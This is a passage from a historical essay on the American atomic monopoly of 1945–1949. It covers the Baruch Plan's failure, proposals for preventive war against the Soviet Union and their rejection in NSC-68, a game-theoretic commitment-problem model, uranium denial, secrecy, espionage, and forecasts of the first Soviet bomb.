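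These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, so the offer fell well short of what Baruch wanted, but the Soviet delegation accepted that the veto should not apply to inspectors' day-to-day decisions. Molotov's cables suggest that he was responding to public criticism as much as looking for a deal, since he told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control. Still, a government that wanted an agreement could have explored the offer.

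Baruch instead pressed for a decision. On 5 December he asked the Commission to endorse his principles in a report due by the end of the year, when the terms of Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands would expire. Ten members approved the report on 30 December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko asked to go through the proposals one by one and again demanded that the ban come first. Baruch had suggested that only would-be violators wanted a veto, which Gromyko called "light-minded". By then the report also recognised that a grave violation might justify self-defence under the Charter, which further weakened Baruch's case for abolishing the veto.

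The Commission approved the report on 30 December, according to a cable sent that evening (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy misdates it to 31 December. The UN record of 14 February 1947 shows the Security Council discussing the report, which the Commission's chairman had sent it on 31 December. The venue matters because the Soviet Union had no veto in the Commission and so did not block the report there. It could block any action in the Security Council, which in March only asked the Commission for another report.

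### Whether agreement was possible

Soviet motives are the strongest reason for doubt. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Holloway thinks the attention Soviet diplomats gave to the United Nations talks does not show that Stalin considered an agreement possible or even desirable. Criticising the American plan and offering a coherent alternative helped him deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, write that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept Gromyko's treaty and proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

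Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. A diplomat's recollection after so long is not conclusive, and Gromyko had reason to present the deadlock as inevitable. But his account fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time, since its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted.

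Other historians emphasise the American terms more. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon*, stresses how much more hawkish Baruch's plan was than the one he inherited. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid*, goes further and treats it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), divides responsibility more evenly, arguing that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required.

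Baruch's demands gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but Stalin may also have rejected the original plan. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, in Papers Past, reports a March 1947 speech in which Gromyko objected that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, and that the authority must not meddle in economic life. His objection applied to the Authority itself, which the consultants had invented, and not only to Baruch's additions. Under the consultants' plan, too, foreigners would have explored Soviet territory first, and the Americans would probably have kept their bombs until late in the process.

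This supports Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that the failure was overdetermined. Even if Baruch had accepted the veto, the Soviet Union would still have rejected foreign ownership of its uranium industry. If it had accepted foreign ownership, the Americans would still have wanted to keep their bombs until the controls worked. And if the two governments had agreed on a timetable, Stalin would still have had to give up a weapon he thought essential. The dispute over timing later proved the most negotiable. In October 1948 the Soviet delegation proposed that the ban and the control treaty take effect simultaneously, but the disagreement over ownership and inspection remained.

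Despite the bad political conditions, 1946 was technically an unusually good time for disarmament. An article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) almost forty years later argues that the American stockpile was then so small that the government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs. Inspectors with access to the production records of a few plants could have accounted for nearly all the fissile material ever made. A few years later there was far more material to trace, and a small error in the accounts could have concealed many bombs.

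### Whether the monopoly helped

The monopoly allowed the United States to make a generous offer that no other country could make, and at little immediate risk. Its nine bombs could not win a quick war, and a Soviet bomb was years away, so an American president could have halted production for a time or put some bombs into storage under outside supervision. Such a gesture might have shown Stalin more than any number of promises about the final stage.

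The American monopoly made the offer hard for Moscow to believe. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to accept inspection and foreign ownership at once, in return for an American promise to give up its bombs years later. American factories would keep adding to the stockpile during those years, so the United States would have more to give up when the time came to keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot easily bind itself not to use its later strength. Baruch's offer was also subject to American constitutional processes, so it depended on the Senate, and the Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed in August cut off atomic information even to Britain.

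The lead also affected American thinking. A deadlock would leave the United States as the only country with the bomb, so Baruch could press for a vote in December without worrying much that he might win it and still get no treaty. Stalin could hope for better terms once he had a bomb of his own. Both governments therefore had a reason to wait, though they could not both be right about whom waiting would favour.

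The monopoly probably made agreement harder. If the United States and the Soviet Union had held equal arsenals, they could at least have discussed equal reductions, but in 1946 every schedule had to begin with an unequal sacrifice, and neither government trusted the other enough to go first. The UN Atomic Energy Commission went on debating until it reported its deadlock in May 1948, but the Department of Energy calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947. Any chance of trading the bomb for international control had gone by then, more than two years before the monopoly ended.

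## Proposals for preventive war against the Soviet Union

If Stalin would not accept international control, the United States could still try to keep him from getting the bomb by attacking first. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Pre-emption means striking first at an enemy who seems about to attack. People in the 1940s often failed to distinguish the two, which suited advocates of preventive war because pre-emption is much easier to justify.

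### Military proposals, 1946 to 1948

Early in 1946, Groves wrote a memorandum, listed in the State Department's document collection *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, arguing that a truly realistic United States would let no country have atomic weapons unless it was a firm and fully trusted ally. If any other country began to make them, such a United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. The memorandum was more a complaint that the United States was too idealistic than a plan for war. Groves also expected a Soviet bomb to take twenty years, so by his own forecast there was no need to act soon.

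The board that evaluated the Bikini tests tried to change official policy. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed the board, and most of the other members were generals and admirals. In their final report of December 1947, which Gentile quotes, they predicted that atomic bombs, used together with biological and chemical weapons, could depopulate vast areas of the earth. They thought that offensive measures would generally be the only effective defence. They therefore recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious harm.

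The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change. When they sent him the report, they bracketed the paragraphs on striking first so that he would study them, and told him that the decision was political. Forrestal added his own letter about possible legislation. The law would redefine aggression and "incipient attack", and make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Retaliation normally follows an attack, and Gentile reads the word as a hedge. Congress never passed such a law.

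Most of what the board wrote could describe pre-emption. Whether it also covered preventive war depends on how early an attack counts as incipient, and Major General Orvil Anderson of the air force took a very broad view. In a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, he argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, the work at Kurchatov's laboratory was already an act of war, and bombing it would have been self-defence. Stalin could have used the same argument to justify bombing Oak Ridge. Anderson taught this doctrine to senior officers at the Air War College, which he ran from 1947.

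Some officers were more direct in private. In a classified memorandum to the navy's General Board in April 1948, Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served on the Bikini board, recommended a preventive war with heavy use of atomic weapons. But eighteen months later he told Congress that bombing cities was barbaric.

### Russell, Churchill and the ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He now wanted a world government strong enough to prevent another world war, and he thought the American monopoly offered a brief chance to create it. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins 1994) traces his position through more than a dozen public statements and several private letters.

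On 1 September 1945 Russell told a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. In October he proposed a confederation of states with its own armed forces. He wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join after time to reflect, a war against it would be justified and a pretext would be easy to find. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a sufficiently powerful alliance could invite the Soviet Union to join and threaten it with war if it declined. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

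He was already losing confidence nine days before that speech, when he wrote to Albert Einstein that frightening Russia offered the only hope of peace, and a slender one. In March 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, he repeated the proposal but would not say whether he expected Moscow to give way. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille that communism must be wiped out and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. That November he said at Westminster School that if Soviet policy did not change, the choices were a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he had called for war, and he denied it.

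In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter a year later. In 1959 Russell told a BBC interviewer that he had indeed favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war and did not repent of it. He explained the denial by saying he had forgotten. Perkins finds it hard to believe that Russell forgot his public statements, some of which he had referred to as recently as 1951, but plausible that he forgot one private letter. Perkins suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, also wanted to draw attention away from how harsh the letter was.

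Perkins defends Russell's denials by arguing that he never called for war outright. From 1945 to 1947 Russell wanted to threaten war and expected the threat to succeed. He recommended the threat while expecting a refusal only in the letter to Marseille. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, a later article in the same journal, likewise presents his policy as a conditional threat meant to prevent war. This is fair to Russell's intentions, but it makes the policy sound safer than it was. Russell admitted in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. Stalin had refused much smaller demands in London because he thought giving way would invite more. He would probably also have refused an ultimatum to open his country to international control, leaving Washington to choose between starting a war and backing down in public.

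Perkins also contrasts Russell with the Pentagon, which he accuses of planning surprise attacks in Broiler and Trojan. The comparison is unfair to the planners, because both plans assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. That is why they opened with the loss of so much of Europe.

Winston Churchill, leader of the opposition from 1945 to 1951, also wanted to present Moscow with demands while only the West had the bomb. He argued for this publicly in October 1948, saying that a settlement without bloodshed was more likely before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons than after. He went further in private. In April 1948 the American ambassador in London, Lewis Douglas, reported that Churchill wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed. According to a second-hand account in an American intelligence file, he had urged a visiting senator in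 1947 to have the president strike first. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper from the files of the US Defense Department, says that he and Russell both thought Stalin might require the treatment that Hitler should have received. After Churchill became prime minister again in 1951, he pressed for a summit meeting with the Soviet leaders.

### The calls of 1950

The most famous remark in favour of preventive war comes from John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and design the implosion bomb. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock. Writers usually date the remark to about 1950. No record of it from that time is known, though it fits the hard line he took on the Soviet Union elsewhere.

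The public argument peaked that summer, when the United States was fighting in Korea and the Soviet Union had had the bomb for a year. On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke at the Boston naval shipyard. According to *What Are We Waiting For*, a web page about the controversy, he compared his audience with the American revolutionaries, who had started a war in a holy cause, and urged his listeners to become "aggressors for peace". He said the country should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech.

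Within days Anderson gave a newspaper interview. Time's *Background For War* (1950) quotes him as saying that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. Vandenberg, the head of the air force, removed him from the Air War College. Truman said in a broadcast about Korea on 1 September that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators" (Truman Library, 1950). Matthews kept his post until the following summer.

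| Date | Who | What they wanted | Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1946 | Groves | Destroy any untrusted country's means of making atomic weapons | Not yet tested |
| 1945–1948 | Russell | Threaten war to impose international control | Not yet tested |
| December 1947 | Bikini evaluation board | Redefine aggression so that American forces could strike first | Not yet tested |
| April 1948 | Ofstie | Preventive war with atomic weapons | Not yet tested |
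| April 1948 | Churchill | Demand a Soviet withdrawal in Germany under threat of atomic attack | Not yet tested |
| About 1950 | Von Neumann | Attack at once | Probably tested |
| August 1950 | Matthews | Be willing to start a war to compel peace | Tested |
| August–September 1950 | Anderson | Bomb the Soviet atomic plants | Tested |

While the monopoly lasted, most of these people wanted to threaten war or to widen the conditions for striking first, and the officers among them gave their advice largely through official channels. The most explicit public calls for preventive war came when the Soviet Union could already retaliate with atomic weapons. Fear explains much of the timing, because few Americans worried about a Soviet bomb until there was one. Time estimated that the Soviet Union probably had between ten and sixty bombs, and pointed out that Anderson could hope to destroy the factories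 but not the bombs already made and hidden.

### Why a shrinking lead can lead to war

Those who favoured war may have been rational. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys things that both sides value and both should prefer some settlement. One answer is the commitment problem, which had already made the Baruch Plan hard for Moscow to believe. A declining state that cannot rely on a rising rival's promises may prefer to fight while the odds are good.

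A small example shows when this happens. Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 1 to its holder in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the leader wins with probability p1, and the winner holds the prize in both periods. If they wait and fight in the second, the leader wins with the lower probability p2. A war in either period costs the leader cL and the follower cF. By fighting at once, the leader can expect

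2p1 − cL.

The follower's best offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. It would be glad to promise the whole prize in the second period as well, but by then it could fight and expect 1 − p2 − cF for itself, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the leader with at most p2 + cF. The best bargain the leader can count on is therefore worth 1 + p2 + cF over the two periods, and war is better if

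2p1 − 1 − p2 > cL + cF.

With p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.5, the left side is 0.3. If each side loses 0.1 by going to war, the leader can expect 1.7 from fighting now but at most 1.6 from a bargain, so it attacks. The follower can expect only 0.1 from the war. Both would be better off if the leader got 1.75 and the follower 0.25, but the follower cannot make its promise for the second period binding.

If p1 is only 0.7, the left side becomes −0.1, and the leader should prefer the bargain even if war cost nothing. With p2 at 0.5 and costs of 0.1 on each side, an attack makes sense only if the leader's chance of winning is above 85 per cent. Nobody planning a war with the few bombs of 1946 and 1947 could have promised a quick victory at those odds. A long war offered a better chance of winning eventually, but it would have cost far more. Even with p1 at 0.9, the leader has no reason to fight once the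 combined costs exceed 0.3.

The growth of the arsenal also weakened the case for an early attack. The argument for preventive war depends on the leading country's position getting worse, but between 1946 and 1949 the American arsenal grew quickly while the Soviet Union had no bombs. An attack in 1947 would have used a handful of bombs, and one in 1949 could have used well over a hundred. By this reasoning, the best time to attack was just before the first Soviet test, but the United States did not know when that would be.

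Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount relative to the costs of fighting, so a bargain can still succeed if it stops the shift. If international control had kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb, p2 would have stayed at 0.9, the left side of the formula would have been −0.1, and the leader would have had no reason to attack. Russell hoped to achieve roughly this with his ultimatum.

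Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), that a rival usually chooses whether to build the weapon that will make it stronger. If the leader can detect the programme and would gain by destroying it, the rival may not start, for fear of attack. Neither condition held for the Soviet bomb, because the Americans could not find the important plants and the Soviet army could inflict very heavy losses in response to any attack. In their later book on nuclear proliferation, they argue that Soviet conventional strength was the main reason Washington could not credibly threaten a preventive war.

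The example leaves out Matthews and Anderson's fear that a later war would bring atomic bombs down on American cities. The leader's costs of war would then be much higher in the second period, and a tough opponent could exploit that. Suppose those costs rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and the follower offers the leader the least it would accept instead of the most the follower would give. The leader's second-period share falls to p2 − 0.4, or 0.1, so waiting is worth 1.1 in total. An immediate war is worth 1.3 even if p1 is only 0.7. A pessimist could therefore favour war even at fairly poor odds.

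But this pessimist has to assume that once the Soviet Union had the bomb, it could extract enormous concessions from the United States by threatening atomic war. The Americans had not managed that against a country with no atomic weapons, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics suggest that few nuclear states have managed it since. If Soviet threats were no more effective than American ones, waiting was much less dangerous than it looked in 1950.

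### Military reasons for refusal

More bombs would have reached their targets in a preventive attack than under the war plans, which assumed that Stalin would start the war. The president could have chosen the date, had the bombs assembled and the bombers moved overseas beforehand, and perhaps caught the Soviet defences unprepared. But the Harmon committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender even if every bomb reached its target.

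The United States could not have carried out the attack that Groves had in mind, which would have destroyed only a bomb programme, because it did not know where the Soviet plants were. American crews could have bombed only cities and known industries, and that would have meant a general war. Even if they had found and bombed the plants, Stalin would hardly have let the raid go unanswered.

Stalin would most likely have responded to an attack by sending his army into Western Europe. Time judged in 1950 that Western Europe would be worth more to the Soviet Union than everything the United States could destroy by bombing. European governments would have been the first to suffer the consequences of a war they had not started. Truman would have had to disclose the plan to the British to ask permission to use their airfields, or risk losing the bases by not asking.

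### Moral and constitutional objections

The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Asking for a declaration before attacking would have given up surprise, and the Soviet army could have moved before the bombers did. But a president who attacked without a declaration would have begun a world war on his own authority. Forrestal's proposed law would have eased this difficulty by settling the question in advance. A president could still act without a declaration, as Truman did when he sent troops to Korea in 1950, but Truman was answering an invasion and had the support of the United Nations.

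Many Americans also thought that starting such a war would be wrong. They had condemned Japan for attacking Pearl Harbor without warning less than ten years earlier, and American prosecutors had just tried German leaders for waging aggressive war. Silverstone (2007) argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* that American politicians and citizens shared a norm against preventive war for decades after 1945. The 1950 episode partly supports him, because Matthews's and Anderson's superiors repudiated them within days. But leaders' public disapproval does not show that everyone shared the norm, and the letters Matthews received and the long discussion in *Time* suggest that a good many Americans were at least tempted by preventive war.

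Truman's feelings about the bomb made him unlikely to order a surprise attack. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, citing the horror of killing so many people. Wellerstein, in his book on Truman, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that the president was "deeply antagonistic to nuclear weapons" and associated them with murder. According to Ross's review of the book (*Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, 2026), Wellerstein thinks Truman had believed Hiroshima was a military target and had not expected the second bomb so soon. On this account, Truman spent the rest of his presidency trying to keep the decision to use the bomb in his own hands. His refusal to give the armed services custody of the bombs in July 1948, at the height of the Berlin crisis, is good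 evidence for this.

Some evidence points the other way. Truman approved the expansion of the arsenal and the development of the hydrogen bomb, though Ross stresses the domestic pressure on him to do so. In January 1952, frustrated by the truce talks in Korea, he wrote a private note, never sent, in which he imagined giving Moscow ten days to comply with his demands or face all-out war. Ross also finds that Wellerstein covers 1945 to 1950, the years most relevant here, more briskly than Hiroshima or Korea. Truman's revulsion was probably genuine, but he never received a plan for preventive war that promised a quick victory, so nobody can tell how he would have responded to one.

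Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the late 1940s. That is a fair criticism of Truman's account of military planning, but it is not evidence that he had ever favoured attacking first.

### The rejection in NSC-68

The policy Truman approved in November 1948 had already ruled out starting a war. His government set out its reasons more fully in the spring of 1950, in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, oversaw the drafting. Truman received the paper on 7 April 1950 but signed off on it only after the Korean War had begun, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. *NSC 68* considered four courses: carrying on as before, isolation,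 war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength, which it recommended.

NSC 68, the policy paper that Paul Nitze and his colleagues drafted in 1950, took the argument for preventive war seriously but rejected it. Supporters of such a war claimed that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the West, and that free countries would never mobilise fully except in wartime. NSC 68 called the second claim powerful in the light of history. But it judged that the case for war depended on an attack strong enough to give the West a decisive advantage, and that the United States could not deliver one. It estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate, that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and that the struggle that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe.

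NSC 68 gave equal weight to the consequences of a preventive war, even though they could not be measured. It predicted that Americans would probably support the war once it began, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Europe, would doubt that the West had made an honest attempt at a settlement. This would make it difficult to build a satisfactory international order after the war, and victory would do little to settle the contest between the two political systems.

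NSC 68 rejected preventive war but allowed pre-emption. The United States might strike first if a Soviet blow was "on its way or about to be delivered", and the paper argued that modern weapons made it more important to land the first blow. This exception was much narrower than what the Bikini board had asked for, because a Soviet arms programme, however alarming, would not have met it. NSC 68 also rejected Russell's approach, stating that the United States was not prepared to use the threat of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements.

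### How close the United States came

Historians disagree about how seriously Washington considered preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), found the idea surprisingly widespread in the American government, and an H-Diplo/ISSF review introduction notes his view that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars believe. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, in *War for Peace* (1990), covered the debate from 1945 to 1955 and also treated preventive war as more than a fringe idea. But Trachtenberg's article covers 1949 to 1954, when the monopoly was over. Interest in preventive war seems to have grown as Americans watched their advantage disappear, and much less of it reached the president during the monopoly.

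During the monopoly, the military objections were enough to rule out preventive war, so the United States had no useful option to start one even though it physically could. The early 1950s offer some evidence on whether the moral objections would have held if the military ones had disappeared. By 1953 the American stockpile had passed a thousand weapons, while the Soviet one was still small. That September President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. By January 1955 his government had formally rejected preventive war.

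The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet army was still in Germany and Soviet bombs could by then have destroyed London and Paris. But Eisenhower's doubts went beyond the likely losses. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do after defeating the Soviet Union, if everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok were in ruins, without a government or communications.

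## The Soviet bomb: efforts to delay it and forecasts of its date

Washington tried to delay the Soviet bomb, though it was not prepared to go to war to stop it. During the Second World War Groves had begun buying up the world's uranium, and in 1946 Congress passed a strict secrecy law. Each extra year of monopoly would give American leaders more time to use whatever options it offered, provided they had some idea how many years were left.

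### Buying up the uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium around the world. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, in 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to protect their supplies from the Soviet Union. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the United States also had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet plants often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 per cent.

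Groves wrote in a secret letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output. He was counting only countries that were already producing uranium, though later writers often turn his figure into 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. For large deposits of poor ore, which might take ten years or more to develop, he put the Trust's share at 35 per cent and divided the rest between the Soviet Union and Argentina. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its ore unless "costs of production are completely disregarded". He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least a hundred tons, and Soviet search teams had by then taken about three times that much from Germany.

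At the end of the war, American troops removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy, as Holloway recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Groves also had American aircraft bomb a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. From April 1946, according to Steury, Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. He credits the restrictions to COCOM, the Western committee on export controls, but COCOM was not founded until 1949, so individual governments must have imposed the earlier ones.

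In 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds from American companies. Groves had the order approved because a refusal would have hinted at the American project and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*). The amount was too small to make much difference.

### Secrecy and the Smyth Report

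The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a legal category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Anyone who passed such data to a foreign country in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. Before the law passed, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, had already described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence.

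The American government had also published a good deal itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, the scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, and the army wanted to set a clear limit on what people could say. Groves expected newspapers to work out the general picture anyway, so he let Smyth say which methods of making fissile material had worked, and roughly how, but not give the details.

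The report probably saved the Soviet Union less time than critics feared. They reasonably objected at the time that a country starting from nothing would need the general picture most and would discover the details along the way. But Soviet intelligence had already supplied much of the same information, and Soviet scientists pursued every route to fissile material instead of only the best.

The Soviets certainly read the Smyth Report closely. Its first edition contained a sentence about an unforeseen build-up of fission products that had very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from working. Princeton University Press's September edition omitted the sentence, but the Russian translation included it. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that a Soviet expert had compared the two editions. The expert may not have needed to compare them, because a reader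 of Wellerstein's blog found the sentence in the 1945 British edition as well.

### The Soviet crash programme

When the war in Europe ended, Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow had fewer than a hundred staff, by Oleynikov's account, and seven tons of uranium oxide. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for about four hundred more people, a small number compared with the workforce at Oak Ridge.

Stalin's edict of 20 August, issued through the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), expanded the work. He set up a Special Committee of nine men under Beria, only two of them scientists. They were to survey the Soviet Union for uranium, exploit deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries, build the factories and produce a bomb. Nobody outside could interfere with the work or ask about it without permission. Stalin also put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. In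 January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in 1951. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, some 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that this need to find uranium was the great difference from the Manhattan Project, which had always had enough ore. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from.

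The Soviet Union's first large supply of uranium came from defeated Germany. In May 1945 the physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, dressed as colonels of the secret police, inspected a factory in Berlin and learned from its records that another company, Rohes, had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. A Rohes manager under arrest said that it was in a town called Neustadt. There were ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone, and in the tenth the two men found more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a tannery. Another Soviet team found nearly a hundred tons at the bombed plant near Berlin. Kurchatov put the total from Germany at 300 tons of uranium compounds. This was enough to start both the first Soviet reactor, which needed 46 tons of uranium, and the first production reactor, which needed 150.

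In 1946 Soviet geologists found very large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains of East Germany, and most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe. Prisoners mined more uranium for the project in Central Asia. Very few of them ever went free, according to Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb, quoted in The New York Review of Books.

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor in December 1946. Beria, who was watching, asked "Is that it?" and how he could be sure it was working. In June 1946, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) had ordered a new design bureau to build Soviet versions of both American bombs, the plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico and the uranium gun bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The plutonium bomb came first because the Soviet enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Khariton later said that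 he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Holloway writes that the Soviet project still missed the government's target of about the end of 1947, and that Beria had to warn Stalin it would. Problems with plutonium production, including a shutdown of the first production reactor, delayed it further. The Soviets tested their first bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin's edict. They did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November, or for a third until 28 December.

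### What espionage saved and what the uranium shortage cost

Most estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet bomb project are between one and two years. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the 1949 test, puts it at a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Holloway is more cautious and thinks the stolen information saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation's summary of his book (1995). Fuchs was probably the most valuable source, but historians are still finding others. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos whose role stayed hidden for seventy years.

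These estimates are hard to check because a bomb needs both a design and enough fissile material. If Soviet plutonium was going to be ready in the summer of 1949 with or without spying, the stolen design saved time only if Soviet physicists would have needed longer than that to produce their own. If they would have needed until 1951, it saved two years. Plutonium was so scarce after the test that production, rather than design, probably held up the first bomb.

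One piece of intelligence may have saved the Soviet Union a year or so. Fuchs reported that plutonium from a reactor undergoes spontaneous fission, which would set off the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, so without his report they might have learned this only after their production reactor started in 1948. They would then have had to develop implosion in a hurry. Los Alamos, with more resources and a larger staff, took about a year to do that after making the same discovery in 1944.

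The Soviet bomb depended on the country's own physicists as well as its spies. The physicists had calculated in 1941, before the German invasion stopped their work, that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. Holloway thinks they could have built one without the intelligence, though more slowly. Kurchatov had to hide where his information came from, so many of his staff credited him with remarkable scientific intuition.

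Historians agree that the shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet project, but they are less willing to say by how much. The best clue is Kurchatov's remark, reported by Khariton, that the German uranium had saved a year. Oleynikov takes this to mean a year off the whole project, while Holloway takes it to mean a year off the first reactor, in which case later delays might have reduced the time saved on the bomb. If 300 tons saved about a year, denying the Soviets uranium could plainly have prolonged the American monopoly. But Soviet forces had seized that uranium before the monopoly was two months old, and the Trust could not buy mines in East Germany.

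The project's twenty-month delay is a poor measure of the Trust's success, because technical problems at the reactor caused some of it and Kurchatov's original schedule was probably too optimistic.

### The forecasts

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collected many of the American forecasts. The table lists some of them alongside the official estimates that Steury describes.

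| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3 to 4 years | 1947–1948 | Any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up |
| September 1945 | Groves | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–1955 | Science would be quick, industry slow |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | 1950–1965 | Depended on how all-out the effort was |
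| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | 1951 | Szilard and others respected Soviet physicists |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 1960–1965 | Assumed complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 | Weighed motive, talent, industry, starting point and uranium |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | – | 1950–1953 | Soviet industry, German help and American experience |
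| July 1948 | CIA | – | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | American experience and Soviet uranium |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | – | January 1951 | Shortage of uranium |

In the table, only Bush and Conant expected the bomb too soon. Some forecasts outside the table were also too early. Senator Arthur Vandenberg gave the Soviet Union perhaps two years in December 1945, though by April 1946 he was saying five. At the other extreme, the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union still had no bomb by 1970. Oppenheimer wrote that year that it would not have one "for a long time to come". When a lawyer read this back to him at a hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer called it a bad guess.

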